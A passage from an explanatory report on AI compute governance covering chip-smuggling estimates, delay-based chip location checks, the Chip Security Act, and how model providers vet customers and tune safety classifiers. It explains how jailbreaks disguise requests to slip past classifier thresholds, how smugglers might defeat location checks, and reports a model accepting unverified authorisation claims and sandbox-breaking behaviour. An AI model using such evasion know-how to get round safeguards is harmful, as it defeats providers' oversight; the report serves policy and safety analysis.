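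The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each of them sells, so it does not need a detection rate. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000 chips a year. Reporters could find such sellers because reselling these chips is legal within China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops the following month and spoke to 11, one of which described a single order for 2,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen, scales up the total to include the rest, and arrives at a median of about 700,000 H100e.

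The combined estimate averages the two simulations. It gives more weight to diversion but still ends up closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails that pull the middle of the average upwards. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. Their errors overlap to some extent, since five cases appear in both sets of evidence. The *Financial Times* also found servers on sale in China in mid-2025, part of a trade it put at over $1 billion in about three months, and some of them may be the ones in the largest American indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

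### The two largest cases

About 250,000 of the 282,000 H100e on the diversion list come from just two cases.

The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Federal prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors identify only $510 million worth, from April and May 2025, as having reached China. But they also say that the front company had nowhere to put most of what it bought, and that the defendants diverted most of it to China through brokers. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations on the list in court.

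The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000, which would amount to 111,000 H100e, as allegedly diverted. Its model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having been diverted. If all of them were found, the list's total would fall by about two-fifths.

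Chips that are unaccounted for may well be in storage. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that data centres often keep new computers in boxes for weeks or months. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also described how Megaspeed, a customer, had obstructed some inspections, after which Nvidia stopped selling to it. He said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. His assurances deserve some caution because he had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her sensitive information.

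The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had taken place. The blacklisting is therefore weak evidence that the missing chips were smuggled.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told senators people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang blamed a supply chain in which equipment passes through several owners after Nvidia's first sale, and insisted that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Inspections by the manufacturer don't always prevent smuggling. One broker's $120 million order was so large that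 Nvidia staff visited the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

The effect of smuggled chips depends partly on who gets them. A buyer running 2,400 H100s at 30% of full speed would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 operations. If a single developer got all the alleged Supermicro chips, it could finish the same run in under a month. Epoch AI's estimates are totals and do not show how many buyers shared the chips.

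### Other estimates and records

Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated smuggling for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, estimated it for 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, both years |
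|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), with CNAS for 2024 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates fit well within each other's ranges, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for sales per seller from CNAS. Epoch AI's 2025 figure is higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch AI counts about 30% more chips and assumes a larger share of them are Blackwells, which raises its average to about 1.7 H100e per chip, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4.

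C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records instead of modelling the market. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as one item in a much larger contract. Most of these buyers have ties to China's government and defence industry.

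The shipments are worth only about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, because it included only chips that the documents name explicitly. The records are better evidence about buyers than about volume. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run a large one for a laboratory's own use.

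### Computing that never enters China

All of these figures count equipment physically moved into China. Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was generally legal at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy chips. A Chinese company that rents chips does not need a smuggler, and it may get better hardware if the provider runs newer chips than those on the Chinese black market.

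China probably rents more computing power abroad than it gets from smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' Russian account of its research, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented. About 65% of the total would then come from American-designed chips.

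The rental figure is the least certain part of this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, explains that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese customers rent or, as far as its author knows, report it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes a similar complaint and argues that Washington needs KYC checks to find out how companies get around its existing controls. The new duties on data centres could therefore be valuable as a source of information even if they block few customers.

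The institute's forecast seems to predate the remote-access rule, since it ends by urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud services. The rule would make a large difference if companies obeyed it, because Chinese companies would have to spread a million H100s over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to rent them without a licence. Some would more likely move to American data centres, which the rule does not cover, or rent secretly through customers from other countries. The 90-day deadline has not passed, so there is no evidence yet of how many will do either.

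The estimates also omit smuggling before 2024 and after 2025. CNAS thought the volume was still fairly low in late 2023. Epoch AI considers the outlook after 2025 unclear but notes that the recent disruption of several large operations may help reduce smuggling.

### What the controls have achieved

Even with these leaks, China has far less compute than the United States, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the difference. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe it as one of the largest in the country. Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they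 compared their estimate of the campus's full capacity, 286 megawatts, with the capacity of its electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre at about 81,000 H100 equivalents in November 2026 and projects 141,000 for early 2028. The current figure is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The obstacle is the efficiency of Huawei's chips, not the supply of electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt, so a Chinese site using Huawei's chips would do only 40% as much computing as a site with the same power supply using Nvidia's.

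Comparing two sites gives weak evidence of each country's total AI computing power, but better evidence of what China can build with its own chips. Horinger has less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100e that the Institute for Progress attributes to China, and Chinese companies could well have bigger clusters of foreign chips elsewhere.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and attribute its difficulty in catching up to export controls. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smugglers could therefore do more for China by bringing in finished Nvidia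 chips. The figures also suggest that the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have been harder to get around than the ban on the chips.

Black-market prices are further evidence that the ban has an effect, since buyers who get around it can pay much more for chips. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One trader's chips sold for $103 million, compared with about $50 million from the manufacturer.

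Part of the shortage comes from China's own policy. After Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Beijing restricted its import. Chinese regulators have also told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. An American licensing decision or a Chinese import ban can change China's supply more than smuggling does. An H200 counts as one H100e, so if most of the 880,000 chips approved for export were H200s, delivering them would have added more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

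It is harder to tell how far the shortage has delayed Chinese models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, as assumed earlier, a 16-fold shortage would delay models by four halvings, or three years. The institute attributes the smaller gap partly to distillation. Algorithms for language models may also improve faster than that rate, and a country's total compute is a poor guide to what its best developer has for one training run. Some of the gap might have existed without the controls, because American companies were ahead in large language models before October 2022.

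## Engineering trials of chips that report where they are or limit their use

If chips could prove where they were, smuggling estimates could be based partly on measurement instead of guesswork. Engineers have shown that existing Nvidia chips can roughly prove their location, and researchers have proposed future chips that would stop working without permission.

### Timing a signal

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, which researchers call ping-based or delay-based location verification.

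The operator of such a system first sets up landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, often rented from cloud companies. It measures how long signals take to travel between them to learn how the network behaves, and the data centre allows its chips to connect to them. For each check, a landmark sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and records the time. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored inside it, and returns the signature. The landmark records when the reply arrives and uses the matching public key to confirm that this chip sent it.

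The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Suppose a chip's export papers list it in Singapore and a landmark there receives such a reply. The chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, or in neighbouring Shenzhen, because a round trip to Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could still be in Malaysia or on Sumatra. Landmarks elsewhere can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

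A smuggler can easily make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is suspicious. Making the chip seem nearer than it is would require a signal faster than light. A computer in Singapore could forward the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and pass back the answer, but the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

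The figure of 200 kilometres per millisecond applies only to fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds could be up to about 1,500 kilometres away. That still rules out Hong Kong, but precision matters more near a border. China is only about 140 kilometres from Hanoi, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, even at fibre speed. Detours and processing time slow replies on real networks, so an operator needs more landmarks near restricted countries.

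This kind of location check depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If somebody extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could respond on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this possible for an adversary with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same design.

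### From demonstration to deployment

Nvidia's H100 can prove its identity cryptographically, and researchers have used this to demonstrate delay checks on it. Transformer reports that they ran the landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that a network would need little new equipment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, estimated that updating the chips' firmware, their built-in software, might cost less than $1 million. It also estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

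The demonstration is good evidence that the chips can answer such a check, but weak evidence of how well the check would hold up against an owner with months to defeat it. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips, but this is also weak evidence on that point because Google has no reason to evade its own tracking.

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a new Nvidia feature that estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. Customers could choose to install it, initially on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

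The programme covers a small share of the world's AI chips. Even if all its chips were B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful, they would come to about 340,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1.5% of the roughly 22 million that Epoch AI's figures imply existed at the end of 2025. Customers who volunteer for tracking are also unlikely to be smugglers.

Nvidia now intends to make the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. The tool would verify which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. This should make the programme more useful, although a front company that buys servers only to pass them on may not count as a cloud provider.

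Another difficulty is that Nvidia would be checking its own customers. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, but that some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as part of his response to smuggling. If Warren is right, a single count was not enough, but a delay check can at least be repeated every day.

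### Delay checks compared with inspections

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available ways of checking a chip's location. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The team considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security.

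The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks, so the ranking is fairly robust to the assumptions the team varied. But the scenarios are variations on one model, not observations of real smuggling, and Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. He also warned that delay checks have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

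Inspections can also be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse the defendants of setting out dummy servers in Supermicro boxes while the real ones were already on their way to China, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. A dummy could not have signed a challenge from a landmark server, but an inspector can find a genuine chip still in its box, which a landmark server cannot reach.

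A chip that does not respond may be in China, in storage, under repair or behind a faulty network connection. If one chip in a hundred failed to respond for innocent reasons, a million exported chips would produce 10,000 unexplained cases, although many would be at the same sites. Someone would have to investigate them, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles because of its relatively small budget and outdated technology.

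Delay checks would be most useful against false paperwork. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore. If the chips had been required to respond to a landmark in Singapore every week, the discrepancy would probably have shown up soon after delivery.

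### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* notes that senators also added a version to their annual defence bill. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the Act and two other bills to the final defence bill.

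The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone illegally to a restricted country. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit, so the Act would not necessarily require delay checks. It would require only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, and only as far as practicable.

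The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore seem not to cover chips already installed abroad until a company re-exports or transfers them.

Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there is evidence of tampering. They would first have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. An owner could not simply disconnect a chip to avoid detection, because the exporter would have to report the missing confirmation.

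The committee's version gives the department much longer than the original bill did.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

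If the Act became law at the end of 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure caused the longer deadlines. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The criticism is sensible given the allegations about dummy servers, although the department could require surprise visits in its rules.

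Industry groups have called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, asked the House committee for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. They warned that the measures could cost too much and still not work. Critics argued that 180 days was too short because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months.

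Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, has said that Nvidia privately disagreed with the claim of infeasibility. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, also quotes Nvidia as calling software checks "technically feasible to develop". Fleet Intelligence has since made the claim of infeasibility hard to defend for recent Nvidia chips. The claim remains more reasonable for other chips, because some export-controlled chips lack the secure component that signs the replies.

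### What a location does not show

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or why. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The check would give the same result in either case. IAPS therefore treats verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks.

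Location checks would not help enforce the remote-access rule. This matters for export controls because ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, a larger share than the Institute for Progress's figures imply. The checks also would not hinder a criminal who rents a single server, since its chips are where they should be.

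### Chips that limit their own use

Some researchers want chips to enforce rules as well as report on themselves. In one design by Petrie, a chip contains about 10,000 small security blocks, each controlling circuits that the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and the licence issuer returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip, then adds to a usage allowance that falls with each computation. When the allowance runs out, the circuits stop until a new licence arrives. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

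Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the design with two other ways of metering computation on a chip.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks | An attacker must defeat many of them | The blocks are exposed across the chip's surface |
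| One control processor in a sealed enclosure | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown cost in speed |
| The performance counters already on the chip | Cheapest, because they exist | Built for debugging and accessible through firmware |

Ansari places on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", the second lowest of four levels of readiness, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. By one estimate in the paper, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that started now would therefore take effect between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as the earlier example assumed, a model that takes 10^26 operations to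 train today would need less than a hundredth of that by then, and a fixed limit on training compute would no longer cover it.

Metering also measures how much computing a chip does, not what it is used for. An H100 doing 10^15 operations a second could produce about 13 billion tokens in a month from a model with 100 billion active weights. A licence that allows enough computing for an honest business would usually cover a criminal's needs too.

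*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system built around the sealed enclosure. Each AI chip would share its enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which could read everything going into and out of the chip. The guarantee processor would sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other chips. A developer could then prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or any other technical details. The owner could also let somebody else set rules for the processor to enforce. Depending on the arrangement, the owner alone or a group of states acting together might control those rules.

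The use most relevant to limiting misuse is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer would encrypt its weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them, and those chips would run the model only with its safeguards in place. Customers could then use a powerful model privately on their own hardware without being able to copy it or remove its protections. Shevlane doubted that anyone could protect a model well outside the cloud, but controlled deployment would do so if the enclosure resisted tampering.

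The main technical question is whether the enclosure would hold. Petrie and colleagues want it to resist tampering even by states. If it detected an attempt, it would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs statements, and could also disable the chip permanently. The team is confident that some version is feasible but expects early ones to compromise on security. Ansari thinks the enclosure should have to reveal tampering, not prevent it absolutely, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. That goal is more realistic, but someone has to check the chips afterwards, and smugglers who expect no inspection have little reason to avoid tampering.

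### Remote shut-off, privacy and lost sales

Foreign buyers worry that a chip that reports to an American server could also be controlled from one. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia has replied that its chips have no "kill switches" and should not have any. Opponents of the Chip Security Act compare it to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund responds that the Act expressly forbids such backdoors, and a delay check does not require the ability to turn a chip off.

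The worry is still understandable, because some supporters of location checks have also considered remote control. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might lock or slow down chips in restricted places if future chips allowed it. Guaranteed hardware would raise the same issue more directly. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that a chip could stop working unless its firmware was updated about every three months. Whoever controlled the updates could then shut down a foreign data centre by withholding one. Open-source designs and shared control might reassure some governments, but a country that had just lost access to chips would be hard to convince.

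Privacy seems a smaller concern than security for delay checks, since they reveal to the landmark only which chip replied and roughly how far away it is. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that the checks would add a network path to the part of the chip that protects confidential data, and that attackers could disrupt the landmark servers. It reports that CSET preferred to change the chips' firmware, because software alone would be less secure and new hardware could not help chips already in use. R Street is right that a mistake in this firmware could expose customers who have nothing to do with smuggling. Its claim that the new path would defeat the whole purpose of the secure component seems too strong, since that component already exists partly to prove a chip's identity to outsiders. Disrupting the servers would cause missing replies, not false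 proof that a chip was nearby.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. Transformer reports the argument that customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, undermining the American aim of having the world rely on its technology. Huawei currently makes too few chips to replace Nvidia for many customers, though that could change before the Act's deadlines pass. Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory for some customers suggests that it thinks it can absorb any lost sales. It announced this three days before senators questioned Huang about smuggling, so it may also have had little choice.

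## How providers decide who may use a model, and for what

Unlike a location check on a chip, a company that serves a model through an API can find out who its customers are and why they want access by asking them, and can then monitor what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their rules for vetting and monitoring customers, and the most detailed ones concern cybersecurity.

### Accounts, countries and owners

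Most people can use a public model with little more than an account and a way to pay. Providers check identity more closely when a customer wants fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains how security professionals can apply. Individuals need a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie, while companies give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar check of businesses through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant is suitable.

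Country rules apply mostly to companies. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. For its less restricted models, it also considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to give up access, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

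A person's nationality is harder to check. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company suspended two models for everyone after the US government ordered it in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using them, because it could not verify nationality in real time. Ownership rules have a similar weakness, because a provider can see which company opened an account but not necessarily who buys access from that company.

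Proof of identity does not show what a customer intends. It may be more useful for enforcing bans, since someone who has had to show a passport cannot easily open a second account.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, but a model often has only the conversation to judge by, so it usually cannot check a user's claim to have permission to attack a server. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model.

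Anthropic therefore adds safety classifiers, which can block an answer the model would otherwise give. After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, divided into four categories. In the table, an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system.

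| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water system, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
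| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly perform some of these tasks, such as evading antivirus software, but considers the potential harm too great. Security professionals do high-risk dual-use tasks every day with their clients' permission. A request rarely includes proof of that permission, so the classifiers block both honest and dishonest users.

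Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, but not those that normally take a top expert. This applies the idea of marginal risk to individual requests, which is difficult because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. By September, Anthropic had decided to let every user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, but it still blocked help with exploits.

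The list leaves out fraud, scams and cryptocurrency theft. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some topics outside the list and does not consider others harmful.

### What the safety margin does

No classifier can separate these categories perfectly. Anthropic sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, deliberately blocking some that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin.

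Suppose, as a simplification, that a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and that most harmful requests score above 70. A provider that blocks everything above 70 will miss a harmful request that scores 65. If it blocks everything above 40, it will catch that request but also block every harmless one that scores between 40 and 70.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A prompt that disguises a harmful request well enough to lower its score from 80 to 60 would get past the higher threshold but not the lower one. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and Anthropic expects minor ones to reach only material in the margin, such as routine defensive work. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

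Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company expected the safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

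Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a provider needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it achieved something like this with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If there were no other kinds of block, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

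### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a hypothetical provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

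harmful requests blocked = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The classifier makes very few errors, but only about one in every hundred requests it blocks is harmful, and it still lets one harmful request through.

If the provider widened the margin until the classifier caught 99.9% of harmful requests, the false alarm rate might rise to 1%. The classifier would then stop about one more harmful request and block another 90,000 harmless ones. Blocking that many could be reasonable to stop a working attack on a power grid, but it would be absurd to stop a spam email.

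If the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, which is Anthropic's figure, and one session in a thousand were malicious, at least 98% of the interrupted sessions would be innocent.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Wrongly blocking a request does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Some safeguards still apply, since Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes filters on its Opus models too.

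Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable, but some of its other safeguards were invisible at first. Two days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison posted the company's apology on his blog. As Willison (2026) quotes it, Anthropic had reasoned that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback to a weaker model visible. Hidden fallback seems especially bad for researchers, who could unknowingly attribute the weaker model's answers to Fable.

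### Reviewing logs and closing accounts

Some misuse becomes apparent only over many requests. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example makes independent mistakes. An honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, so a provider that banned people after a single alarm would ban most honest customers who sent that many requests. An attacker who sent 100 harmful requests would set off about 99 alarms. Counting alarms would distinguish the attacker from the honest customer fairly well, but an honest penetration tester might set off as many as the attacker.

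Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days so that it can monitor use of its newest models across requests. Automated systems flag suspicious exchanges, which people may then review. Later review can also use more powerful tools than a live filter. In its plan for meeting ASL-3, an earlier internal safety standard, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks.

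A bank or software company may not want a model provider to hold its prompts. Anthropic is testing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. The system runs automated monitoring on records that customers store on their own infrastructure. Eligible customers can continue with no data retention until they adopt it. So for now, the provider would have the least evidence if an intruder took over the accounts of some large, presumably trustworthy organisations.

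When a provider finds misuse, it can restrict the customer's access or close the account. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw special access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

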